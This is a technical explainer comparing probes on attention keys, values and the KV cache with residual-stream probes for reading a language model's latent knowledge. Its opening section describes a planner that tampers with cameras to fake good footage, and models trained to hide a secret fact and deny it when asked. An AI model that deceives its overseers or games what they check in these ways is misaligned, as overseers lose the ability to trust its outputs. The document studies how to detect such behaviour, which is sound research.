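# Probing Attention Keys and Values Versus the Residual Stream for What a Language Model Knows

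## How a transformer stores keys and values, and what a probe reads

A large language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and researchers often train probes to find out what information those vectors carry. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses one of these vectors to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes of language models use the residual stream, the vector that the model holds for each token (a word or piece of a word) and that every layer adds to. Later tokens receive information from this vector only through keys and values, smaller vectors that each layer computes from it and keeps in a cache. Researchers disagree about whether a probe on keys, values or the whole cache detects knowledge that a residual-stream probe misses, and the dispute depends on details of how the model computes and uses these vectors.

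The knowledge a probe looks for is mostly latent knowledge, meaning information that is present in a model's internal state but not stated in its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, popularized the term in 2021 with a report on what it considered an open problem central to alignment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes the usual example from that report, in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planner picks the actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The footage then looks fine, but the prediction model may contain information about the tampering that a developer would want to read out. "Knows" is a loose word for this, and ARC put it in quotation marks.

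Real cases are hard to study because nobody knows the right answers, so researchers build small models with a known secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added models that apply a fact in their replies, such as the user's gender, and deny it when asked. Methods that read internal vectors helped an auditor guess those secrets, but writing the opening of the model's reply and letting the model continue worked better, and it needs no internal access. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, argued that a probe is useful even when it is no more accurate than the model's output or a human judge, as long as it errs on different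 questions.

### One token through one layer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as a set of parts that take vectors from the residual stream as input and add vectors back to it. A residual vector $h_i$ with $d$ entries represents the token at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a $d$ of 4,096.

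The layer starts by normalising the vector. RMSNorm, a common method in current models, divides it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which removes the vector's overall length. Each attention head then multiplies the result by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$x_i = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i), \qquad q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

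These are short vectors, with 128 entries each in Llama-3.1-8B. The head scores the current token's query against the key of every token up to and including itself, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

With scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three tokens, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the values under those weights:

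$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The key of token $j$ determines how much weight the token gets, and its value is what the token passes on. Nothing else about token $j$ enters the attention computation at position $i$ in this layer.

A layer runs many heads side by side, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. It joins their outputs end to end, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time, then makes its own addition:

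$$a_i = [z_i^{1}; \dots; z_i^{H}]\, W_O, \qquad h_i' = h_i + a_i, \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = h_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i'))$$

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final residual vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

### What the model keeps, and what it drops

Generation repeats this for every new token, and without caching, most of the work would be the same each time. Raschka, who writes explainers on model architecture, uses the prompt "Time flies" to show how models avoid the repetition. In a first pass over the prompt, called prefill, the model computes keys and values for both tokens at every layer and stores them in the KV cache. If the model then picks "fast", the next pass processes only that token. Each layer computes a query, key and value for "fast", compares the query with the stored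 keys and the new one, and adds the new key and value to the cache. The stored keys and values remain valid because each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so adding "fast" changes nothing at the positions of "Time" and "flies".

Everything else goes. Once a step is over, an ordinary inference program drops the queries, the attention weights, the head outputs and the MLP outputs, and the residual vectors with them. Someone who wants to probe residual vectors during generation has to catch them as they pass or compute them again, whereas the keys and values of the entire text are still in memory, at every layer. (They add nothing that the residual vectors do not already determine, as Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, proved.)

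The cache takes up, per token,

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times d_{\text{head}} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 128 KB. Keeping the residual vector at every layer instead would take 256 KB, according to the audit by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorKV*. The ratio is a matter of architecture and can go the other way. In the small Qwen3-0.6B the cache needs 112 KB per token and the residual vectors 56 KB.

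Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, pointed out that repeatedly loading these stored keys and values from memory limits how fast a model can generate. He proposed that all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Most current models use a less extreme form of this sharing, grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. *GQA* (2023) introduced it, and Raschka noted in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that by 2026 it had largely replaced separate keys and values for every head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each stored value serves four query heads that may weight it differently.

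The score as written above ignores the distance between two tokens. Rotary position encoding, now the norm, adds this information by rotating each query and key, two entries at a time, through angles proportional to the token's position. Values are not rotated. Because the query and key both rotate, position affects their dot product only through the distance between the two tokens, a property that *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) takes as its starting point. With typical settings and 128 entries per head, the fastest pair of entries rotates by nearly a radian per token and the slowest by a ten-thousandth of a radian. A cached key therefore mixes content with position, and a researcher has to choose whether to probe it before or after the rotation.

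DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, compresses the cache more drastically. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token and layer, plus a small rotary key, and expands the compressed vector into keys and values for all heads:

$$c_j = x_j W_{\text{down}}, \qquad k_j = c_j W_{\text{up}}^{K}, \qquad v_j = c_j W_{\text{up}}^{V}$$

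Here a probe could read $c_j$ itself, from which the model computes both the values and the content parts of the keys. Among the company's 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4 merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, as *KARA* (2026) describes, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shares its global keys and values across layers. Those parts of the cache therefore contain no separate "value of token 57 at layer 12". Nearly all the terminology of key and value probing depends on such an object existing, so a finding about Llama or Qwen models may not apply to these models.

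### Probes, and two other ways to look inside

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector $x$ by a learned weight, adds the products up, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The researcher freezes the model, runs it on labelled examples, collects the vectors, fits $w$ and $b$, and then tests the fit on held-out examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to the study of neural networks and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Their networks were image classifiers, each trained for a single task. In language models, probes often do better on the middle layers than on the last ones.

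Researchers usually report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing an alarm threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one.

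To test whether probes can recover latent knowledge, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's answer was the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They then trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On questions where the two disagree, an AUROC of 1 would mean that the probe tracks the truth, and 0 that it tracks Bob's answers. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. However, the models' errors came from fine-tuning on a keyword, which is much simpler than deception learned in ordinary training.

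The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally acts on the last layer's residual vector, to the residual vector of an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in which the lens, applied to the layer-20 vector at the token "Tower", ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The logit lens also works only on vectors with the residual stream's size and coordinates, so a raw value vector of 128 entries must first pass through the output matrix, whereas a probe can be fitted to any vector.

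Neither instrument shows that the model uses the information detected. A probe's high accuracy shows that the vector correlates with the label, but the model's later layers may not use the relevant direction at all. Activation patching tests for use by intervening. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues copied that same layer-20 vector from "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A cache transplant is the same operation on stored keys and values at chosen positions.

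### Where a probe can attach

One layer offers seven places to take a vector from. The counts below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Site | In the formulas | Numbers per token, one layer | Stays in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $h_i$ | 4,096 | no |
| Query | $q_i$ | 4,096 (32 heads of 128) | no |
| Key | $k_i$ | 1,024 (8 heads of 128) | yes |
| Value | $v_i$ | 1,024 (8 heads of 128) | yes |
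| Head output | $z_i$ | 128 for each of 32 heads | no |
| Layer attention output | $a_i$ | 4,096 | no |
| MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}(\cdot)$ | 4,096 | no |

The choice of which vector to probe measurably affects accuracy. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on vision and language models, at eight points inside each layer. Picking the best combination of point and layer improved on the final residual vector by substantially more than picking the best layer of the residual stream alone. Some of that advantage comes from choosing among more candidates by test accuracy. A fixed rule gives stronger evidence that the choice matters. For language models, always reading the normalised vector that enters the MLP, 60% of the way up the network, recovered 86% of the possible gain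 on average. That vector is the residual stream after one rescaling, so the result does not show that probes should read something other than the stream. The eight points also do not include queries, keys or values taken separately.

Comparisons between a "cache probe" and a "residual probe" often change several things at once, including the site (which vector the probe reads), layer coverage (how many layers it reads from) and position coverage (how many token positions it reads from). Mallen and colleagues' simplest probes read the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, average value vectors over every token of a sentence and, in Llama-2 7B, over eight layers. These two designs differ in all three respects, so better results from value vectors would be weak evidence that values are the better site. Zhang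 and colleagues guard against this by including baselines that average hidden states over many tokens and layers too.

The amount of input also differs. A probe on one residual vector in Llama-3.1-8B gets 4,096 numbers. The full cache of a 500-token text holds about 33 million, 8,000 times as many, which is too many to fit a linear probe to without first averaging, selecting or compressing them. One way to handle many positions is an attention probe, which learns how to weight each token position and is used in some deployed monitors. Despite its name, it usually reads residual vectors rather than the model's own keys and values.

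Probes compared at the same layer and position can still draw on information from different layers and positions. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama3-8B to detect whether a passage in the prompt contradicted a fact the model had memorised. They read the hidden state, the attention output and the MLP output at the final position, one layer at a time. AUROC rose at all three sites up to layer 14, after which the hidden state gave clearly higher accuracy than the other two. But the hidden state at layer 20 is the sum of what all the layers so far have added, while the attention output at layer 20 is one layer's addition. The attention output at the last token is also a weighted mixture of values from the whole text, so a probe that reads only that position still draws on the others.

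## The view that the residual stream already holds everything in the cache

One argument against probing keys and values is that the model computes them from the residual stream, so a probe on the cache can find only information that the residual vectors already held. Qasim and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They wanted to save memory during generation, but the equations they rely on also limit what a probe can find.

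### The reconstruction identity

The argument starts from the formulas for a single layer. With the rotary rotation included, the key and value that go into the cache for the token at position $i$ are

$$k_i = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\, W_K R_i, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\, W_V$$

where $R_i$ is a rotation that depends only on the position. The weight matrices stay fixed after training, and nothing random enters. Anyone who has the residual vector $h_i$, the position and the weights can repeat the multiplication and get the same key and value. In information theory, the conditional entropy of $A$ given $B$ is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains for someone who knows $B$. Here it is zero at every layer $\ell$:

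$$H\left(K^{(\ell)}, V^{(\ell)} \mid h^{(\ell)}\right) = 0$$

Qasim and colleagues extend this from one layer's cache to the rest of the computation. The model computes everything from layer $\ell$ upward from the residual vectors at layer $\ell$, at all positions in the text. Those vectors therefore determine the next-token probabilities, whatever earlier computation produced them. They call this the residual Markov property, after random processes whose future depends only on their present state.

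They checked the claims on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one forward pass they saved the cache and the residual vectors entering each layer, then recomputed the keys and values from those vectors. In layers with full attention, every recomputed entry matched the cache exactly. They also had each model generate 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the highest-scoring token, and each model produced the same text both ways. Finally, they ran SmolLM2-135M on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", and replaced the residual vectors of the French run with those of the Australian one. The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they patched. The KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, was zero between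 the patched run's predictions and the Australian run's.

These tests were almost bound to come out as they did. The run without a cache fed the whole text through the model again at every step, so it shows that the cache holds no information that can't be computed from the text, which is true of any working cache. Replacing every residual vector at a layer makes the rest of the run identical to the other prompt's run, and Qasim and colleagues note that the exact zero follows from using the same weights. The experiments confirm that the software implements the equations, but the equations are the main evidence about what a probe can find.

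The exception was the keys in sliding-window layers, where each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. These make up 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3-4B. Recomputed values still matched there, but recomputed keys did not, because the rotation depended on a token's place in the window and Qasim and colleagues used its place in the text. Running Gemma on this recomputation cut its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance. Li and colleagues, whose AnchorKV paper shares three authors with the earlier one, fixed this by storing each token's position index next to its residual vector and applying the local layers' own rotation settings. The keys then matched bit for bit. The residual vector had therefore lacked only a position number, which a probe for knowledge does not need.

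Exact equality also requires doing the arithmetic in the same order. When Li and colleagues processed the same text in different chunks at 16-bit precision, the model's raw output scores changed by up to 1.25. Residual vectors recomputed afterwards will probably differ slightly from the ones the model used at the time.

### A linear value probe is already a residual probe

For linear probes the identity has a consequence more useful than zero entropy. Write $x_i$ for the normalised residual vector, as before, and let $w$ be the weights of a probe on the value:

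$$v_i \cdot w = (x_i W_V) \cdot w = x_i \cdot (W_V w)$$

The vector $W_V w$ has as many entries as the residual vector, so it can serve as probe weights for $x_i$. For every linear probe on a value, a linear probe on the normalised residual vector at the same layer and position therefore gives the same score on every input. With unlimited training data, the best linear probe on that residual vector predicts any property at least as well as the best linear probe on the value.

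A small example shows both directions of the argument. Suppose the residual vector has three entries, the value has two, and

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = (7, 5, 1)$$

The root mean square of $h$ is 5, so normalising gives $x = (1.4,\ 1,\ 0.2)$ if the learned factors all equal one. The value is then $v = (1.6,\ 1)$. A value probe with weights $w = (2, -1)$ gives a score of $3.2 - 1 = 2.2$. The equivalent probe on $x$ has weights $W_V w = (2, -1, 2)$ and gives the same score, $2.8 - 1 + 0.4 = 2.2$.

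Now take a token with the residual vector $(1, 5, 7)$. It normalises to $(0.2,\ 1,\ 1.4)$, and its value is again $(1.6,\ 1)$. If the property is whether the first entry exceeds the third, a residual probe with weights $(1, 0, -1)$ separates the two tokens, with scores of 1.2 and −1.2. The projection keeps the sum of these entries but discards their difference, so the two values are the same and no value probe, linear or otherwise, can separate the tokens.

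How much a real model discards depends on its dimensions. The table compares the residual vector with the concatenated values of all heads in one layer.

| Model | Residual entries | Value entries, all heads | Directions lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 192 | 384 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 128 | 768 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
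| CodeLlama-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,024 | 3,072 |

The converse can also hold for the rows with a zero. CodeLlama-7B gives every query head its own key and value, so its key and value matrices are square, and a square matrix is invertible unless its determinant is exactly zero. *Slim attention* (Graef and Wasielewski, 2025) uses this to halve the cache by storing only the keys, recovering the layer's input as $x = k\, W_K^{-1}$, and computing the values from that. In such a model, a probe on all of a layer's keys (with the rotation undone) can express exactly the same classifiers as a probe on its normalised residual vector. Grouped-query attention usually makes the matrices too narrow to invert. Qwen3-0.6B uses grouped-query attention but has a square value matrix, because its eight value heads of 128 entries add up to the width of its residual stream. Even with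 a square matrix, recovering a direction that the matrix shrinks takes large probe weights, and a single head still carries only a small part of the vector.

The rotation complicates the picture for keys. For a probe on the cached key,

$$k_i \cdot w = x_i \cdot (W_K R_i w)$$

and the matching residual weights now change with the position $i$. At any one position the probe still has a linear twin, but at the next position it has a different one. In the pair of entries that rotates fastest, a weight that counts in favour of a property at one token counts against it three or four tokens later. The slowest pairs hardly move over a thousand tokens, and a probe trained on many positions can lean on those. A researcher can also undo the rotation first, since the position is known.

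A further step in some models cannot be undone so simply. Under QK-Norm, each head normalises its key after the projection. The Qwen3 models do this, and Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, lists it among the features that Google's Gemma 4 kept from Gemma 3. Leaving the rotation aside, the score becomes

$$k_i \cdot w = \frac{x_i \cdot W_K(\gamma \odot w)}{\mathrm{rms}(x_i W_K)}$$

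where $\gamma$ contains learned factors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The denominator depends on the input, so the score is no longer linear in the residual vector. It is always positive and therefore never changes the sign of one head's score, but it can change the ranking of examples. Two tokens with numerators of 4 and 3 and denominators of 4 and 1 end up with scores of 1 and 3. A probe across several heads adds up scores divided by different numbers. The conditional entropy is still zero, because the key remains a fixed function of the residual vector, but a linear key probe in these models can express classifiers that no linear residual probe matches exactly.

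### Which residual vectors the argument needs

The residual-stream probe equivalent to a value probe reads from the same layer. Qasim and colleagues make a broader claim when they introduce KV-Direct, a scheme that discards old keys and values, keeps one residual vector per token, and recomputes the keys and values from it when needed. They write that a single residual vector "serves all *L* layers". The identity does not support this, because the key at layer 20 is a projection of the residual vector entering layer 20. Multiplying layer 5's residual vector by layer 20's key matrix gives a different result. Their reconstruction test does not support the claim either, because it used residual vectors saved separately at each layer.

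Li and colleagues tested this view on nine models. Projecting a stored residual vector directly into keys and values for other layers produced errors in all 34 settings where the test applied. When they instead reran the layers in between on the residual vectors of the whole text, reconstruction was exact in all 36 settings. Rerunning recovers only later layers, so a vector stored at layer 5 does not give back the cache of layers 0 to 4. Recovering every layer's cache requires storing the vector that enters the first layer. In these models that vector is the token's embedding, which depends only on which token it is, so storing it is equivalent to storing the text and running the model on it again.

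The claim that the residual stream holds the whole cache is true of the full set of residual vectors, one for every layer and position. A typical probe reads only one of them, which on a 500-token prompt in a 32-layer model is one out of 16,000. A value 200 tokens back is a projection of the residual vector at that earlier position. The last token's vector contains only what attention has moved there so far from earlier tokens, mixed with everything else at the last position.

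In some newer designs, the keys and values a layer uses are not all projections of that layer's own residual vector. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes two small Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, in which later layers reuse the keys and values of earlier ones, which are projections of an earlier layer's residual vector. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and computes some values without the residual stream. In the last third of the model's layers, a table supplies one fixed value vector for each token in the vocabulary, regardless of the surrounding text. With 135 million and with 780 million parameters, these models predicted held-out text better than standard ones. A probe on those values could identify the token but learn nothing about the context, while the residual vector at the same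 layer carries both. The result shows that models can do well without context in their deep values, but not that deep values in standard models lack it.

### Present in the vector, but hard to read

In principle, even the single residual vector at the last token contains everything. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different residual vectors at the last token. The proof treats the model as a function of its weights. The model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic) that the distance between two prompts' final vectors is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of choosing weights in that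 set, and they prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for different prompts that produce the same last vector. They compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, and the threshold for counting them as identical was one millionth. If the last vector identifies the prompt, it also determines every key and value the model computed from that prompt. They conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

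The information can still be hard to extract. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt one token at a time. Given the tokens found so far, it tries candidates for the next one, runs the model on each, and keeps the candidate whose residual vector matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the residual vector at every position and must run the model many times. They leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise accepts that the hidden states determine the input and treats computing it as the hard part.

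This weakens the argument from zero conditional entropy, because the same argument applies to the prompt's token numbers, which also determine the whole cache. It would imply that a probe on the token numbers makes a probe on the residual stream redundant, yet nobody expects a linear classifier on token numbers to detect whether a statement is true. Shannon's measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, but a linear probe trained on a few thousand examples is far more limited.

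Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. It starts from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label $Y$, given an input $X$, is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family achieves:

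$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

For a yes-or-no label split evenly between the two answers, the uncertainty without any input is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, about 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the usable information is about 0.85 bits. If no linear probe does better than 0.5, the usable information is zero, however much Shannon information the vector contains. When the allowed predictors include every possible one, usable information equals Shannon information.

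Their main illustration is encryption. An intercepted message has high Shannon information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computing power would decrypt it. It has almost no usable information for an observer who can't break the cipher, and decrypting it creates some. Shannon information can't be created this way, because under the data processing inequality no calculation on $X$ can increase its Shannon information about $Y$. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that the theorem still holds, because a useful feature makes existing information easier to use without adding any. A key or value could in principle be such a feature, easier to read than the residual stream even though it contains nothing new.

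For values and linear probes, however, an inequality of the same kind returns. Any linear probe on $x W_V$ has a twin among the linear probes on $x$, so

$$I_{\text{linear}}(x W_V \to Y) \le I_{\text{linear}}(x \to Y)$$

provided that the probe's weights may be of any size. This is the strongest form of the view, and it concerns the limited kind of reader that researchers actually use. A value probe that beats a linear probe on the normalised residual vector, at the same layer and position, must owe its advantage to the way the probes were fitted, or to chance.

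### How a key or value probe can still win

Probe size matters a great deal when labels are scarce. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, as long as the vectors are in general position. With 2,000 labelled statements, an unrestricted residual probe in Llama-3.1-8B will therefore score perfectly on its training data whether or not it has found a real pattern. The limit is 1,025 examples for a probe on the 1,024 value entries and 129 for one on a single head's 128 entries. If $W_V$ keeps the relevant direction, a smaller probe has less room to overfit. There is some reason to expect $W_V$ to keep it, since training shaped $W_V$ to pass on information the model uses at later tokens, but that reason applies only to such information.

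Researchers normally restrict their probes, most often with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and this changes the comparison. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. For linear predictors with weights of limited size, their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The bound includes the length (norm) of the input vectors but not their number of entries, so having more entries is not a handicap in itself. But the penalty favours some directions over others. In the toy example, a probe for the sum of the first and third entries needs weights of $(1, 0)$ on the value and $(1, 0, 1)$ on the residual vector. The two probes score the same, but the penalty is twice as large on the residual side. A probe needs smaller weights, and so incurs a smaller penalty, when the matrix amplifies the right direction, and it needs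 larger weights when the matrix shrinks that direction.

Compressing the residual vector by hand can't reliably replace the model's own projection. Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value projections of two small models to half their rank, keeping the directions with the most "spectral energy". These directions held more than 95% of the total, but at most 15% of the generated tokens then matched the originals. The small components evidently mattered a lot to the output, so a researcher who keeps only the largest ones before training a probe may discard the relevant signal.

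The layer's normalisation can also give a value probe an advantage, because the twin reads $x_i$ while many residual probes read the raw $h_i$. The raw vectors $(7, 5, 1)$ and $(70, 50, 10)$ produce the same value, but a linear probe on them gives scores that differ by a factor of ten before the bias is added. If vector length varies from token to token for reasons unrelated to the label, it adds noise to the raw probe. The common step of rescaling each entry across the data set does not remove this noise, because the vectors still differ in length from token to token. The best fixed site in the comparison by Odonnat and colleagues was also a normalised vector. Normalisation alone may therefore explain a gap between a value probe and a raw residual probe.

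Pooling over layers gives a cache probe vectors that have no twin at any single layer. It might seem that the last residual vector should suffice, since each layer only adds to the stream. But suppose that a direction $u$ reveals the property at layer 10. At layer 20 the same probe gives

$$u \cdot h^{(20)} = u \cdot h^{(10)} + u \cdot (\text{everything layers 10 to 19 added})$$

and the last term can blur or cancel the signal. A probe that reads values at both layers avoids this problem, and so would one that reads the residual vectors at both.

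The same goes for pooling over positions, where averaging and projecting can trade places:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} v_j = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x_j\Big) W_V$$

A linear probe on averaged values therefore has a twin on averaged, normalised residual vectors, so a fair comparison pools both.

Attention heads do something that a plain average does not. A head's output is also a projection of pooled residual vectors,

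$$z_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j\Big) W_V$$

but the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ differ from one input to the next. If a single token out of 500 reveals the property and a head puts 90% of its weight there, the head's output carries that token's signal at 0.9 of full strength, against 0.002 in the plain average. No fixed linear probe on the residual vectors can reproduce those weights, although the residual vectors determine them completely. A residual probe can make up the difference by borrowing the model's attention weights or, like an attention probe, learning its own.

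## The view that values and keys are easier to read than hidden states

Every linear probe on a value has an equivalent on the residual stream, but many uses of a model's internal vectors involve no trained probe. For example, a search engine may turn each document into a single vector, called an embedding, and rank documents by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. Cosine similarity has no trained weights that could filter out the irrelevant parts of a vector, so two kinds of embedding that contain the same information can produce very different rankings. Zhang and colleagues make the most direct case that the cache is easier to read without any training. They find that averaging a model's values over a text captures the text's meaning much better than averaging its hidden states.

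### The pull of the next token

Their argument starts with the training objective, which is to raise the score that the unembedding matrix gives to the token that actually followed. Zhang and colleagues show that this is a case of contrastive learning, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes the rest apart. Here it pulls the last layer's residual vector toward the correct token's vector in the unembedding matrix and away from all the others. A residual vector can produce good next-token predictions without representing what the whole text is about.

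They illustrate the problem with two sentences. One describes months of negotiations over a merger and ends with the CEO saying the deal was "done". The other describes a patient's recovery and ends with the surgeon saying the procedure was "done". Just before the last word, much the same words could come next in both, such as "done", "complete" or "successful". The two last-layer vectors may therefore be close together, although the sentences have little else in common.

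Other work on embeddings, including *ReverseEOL* (2026), starts from the same premise. In *KV-Embedding*, Tang and Yang (2026) add that the final token's keys and values, taken at every layer, contain a compressed view of the whole text. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They applied the logit lens to embeddings from three models and found that the top tokens were mostly frequent words with little meaning. They then decomposed the unembedding matrix into its singular directions and removed those with the largest and smallest singular values from the embeddings, which raised scores on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) by up to 14.1%. But this method is a fixed linear map of the hidden states, so the hidden states already contained the useful content, and a trained linear probe could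 have learned to ignore the same directions.

The pull towards predicting the next token should be strongest at the end of the network, where only the unembedding matrix uses the vector. Later layers compute keys and values from a middle layer's hidden state, so training also adjusts that state to help predict much later tokens. The argument therefore explains bad embeddings from the last layer better than bad embeddings from the middle ones. It also gives little reason to prefer the value at the same token, which can't restore a difference that the hidden state has lost. The word "merger" affects both the hidden state and the value at its own position, so a probe that reads all positions can detect it in either.

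Zhang and colleagues have a separate reason for preferring values. In truth-conditional semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the set of conditions under which it would be true. Nobody can list those conditions for a real sentence, so Zhang and colleagues approximate them with the probabilities of different continuations. A sentence influences its continuation through attention, which delivers values, so they expect averaged values to reflect the continuation, and with it the meaning, better than hidden states do. The approximation is loose, because a French translation has the same truth conditions as the English original but continues in different words.

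### From many values to one vector

Their basic method, value aggregation, has three steps. It joins the values of all heads at a token into one vector, averages these vectors over the $n$ tokens of the text, and averages the results over a chosen set of layers $S$:

$$v_j^{(\ell)} = [v_j^{\ell,1}; \dots; v_j^{\ell,H}], \qquad \bar v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j^{(\ell)}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S} \bar v^{(\ell)}$$

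They tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen-3 8B. To choose the layers, they measured how well each layer's averaged values performed at retrieval on separate development data, and kept the layers that did consistently well. These were layers 20 to 27 in LLaMA-2, and 26, 27, 29, 30 and 31 in Qwen-3. In LLaMA-2, every query head has its own value head, so $e$ has 4,096 entries, as many as a hidden state. Qwen-3 uses grouped-query attention, so $e$ has only 1,024.

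Zhang and colleagues first compared values and hidden states one layer at a time. They took texts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, and cut each at a random point in its middle half. For every first part, they ranked all the second parts by similarity and checked whether the right one came first, in the top five or in the top ten. They averaged values and hidden states over tokens in the same way. Values improved steadily with depth and did better than hidden states in the deeper layers on all three measures. Hidden states did better only in the earliest layers, after which their results dropped quickly and recovered only in part.

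Zhang and colleagues also tested how far ahead each vector could predict, scoring predictions by the average of one over the correct token's rank. For the immediate next token, the last hidden state scored above 0.7 and values about 0.5. For tokens further ahead, values scored 0.10 to 0.15 higher. Part of that lead may come from the continuation itself, because their formula weights the values by the attention paid from the later position, and the query there already reflects that position's token.

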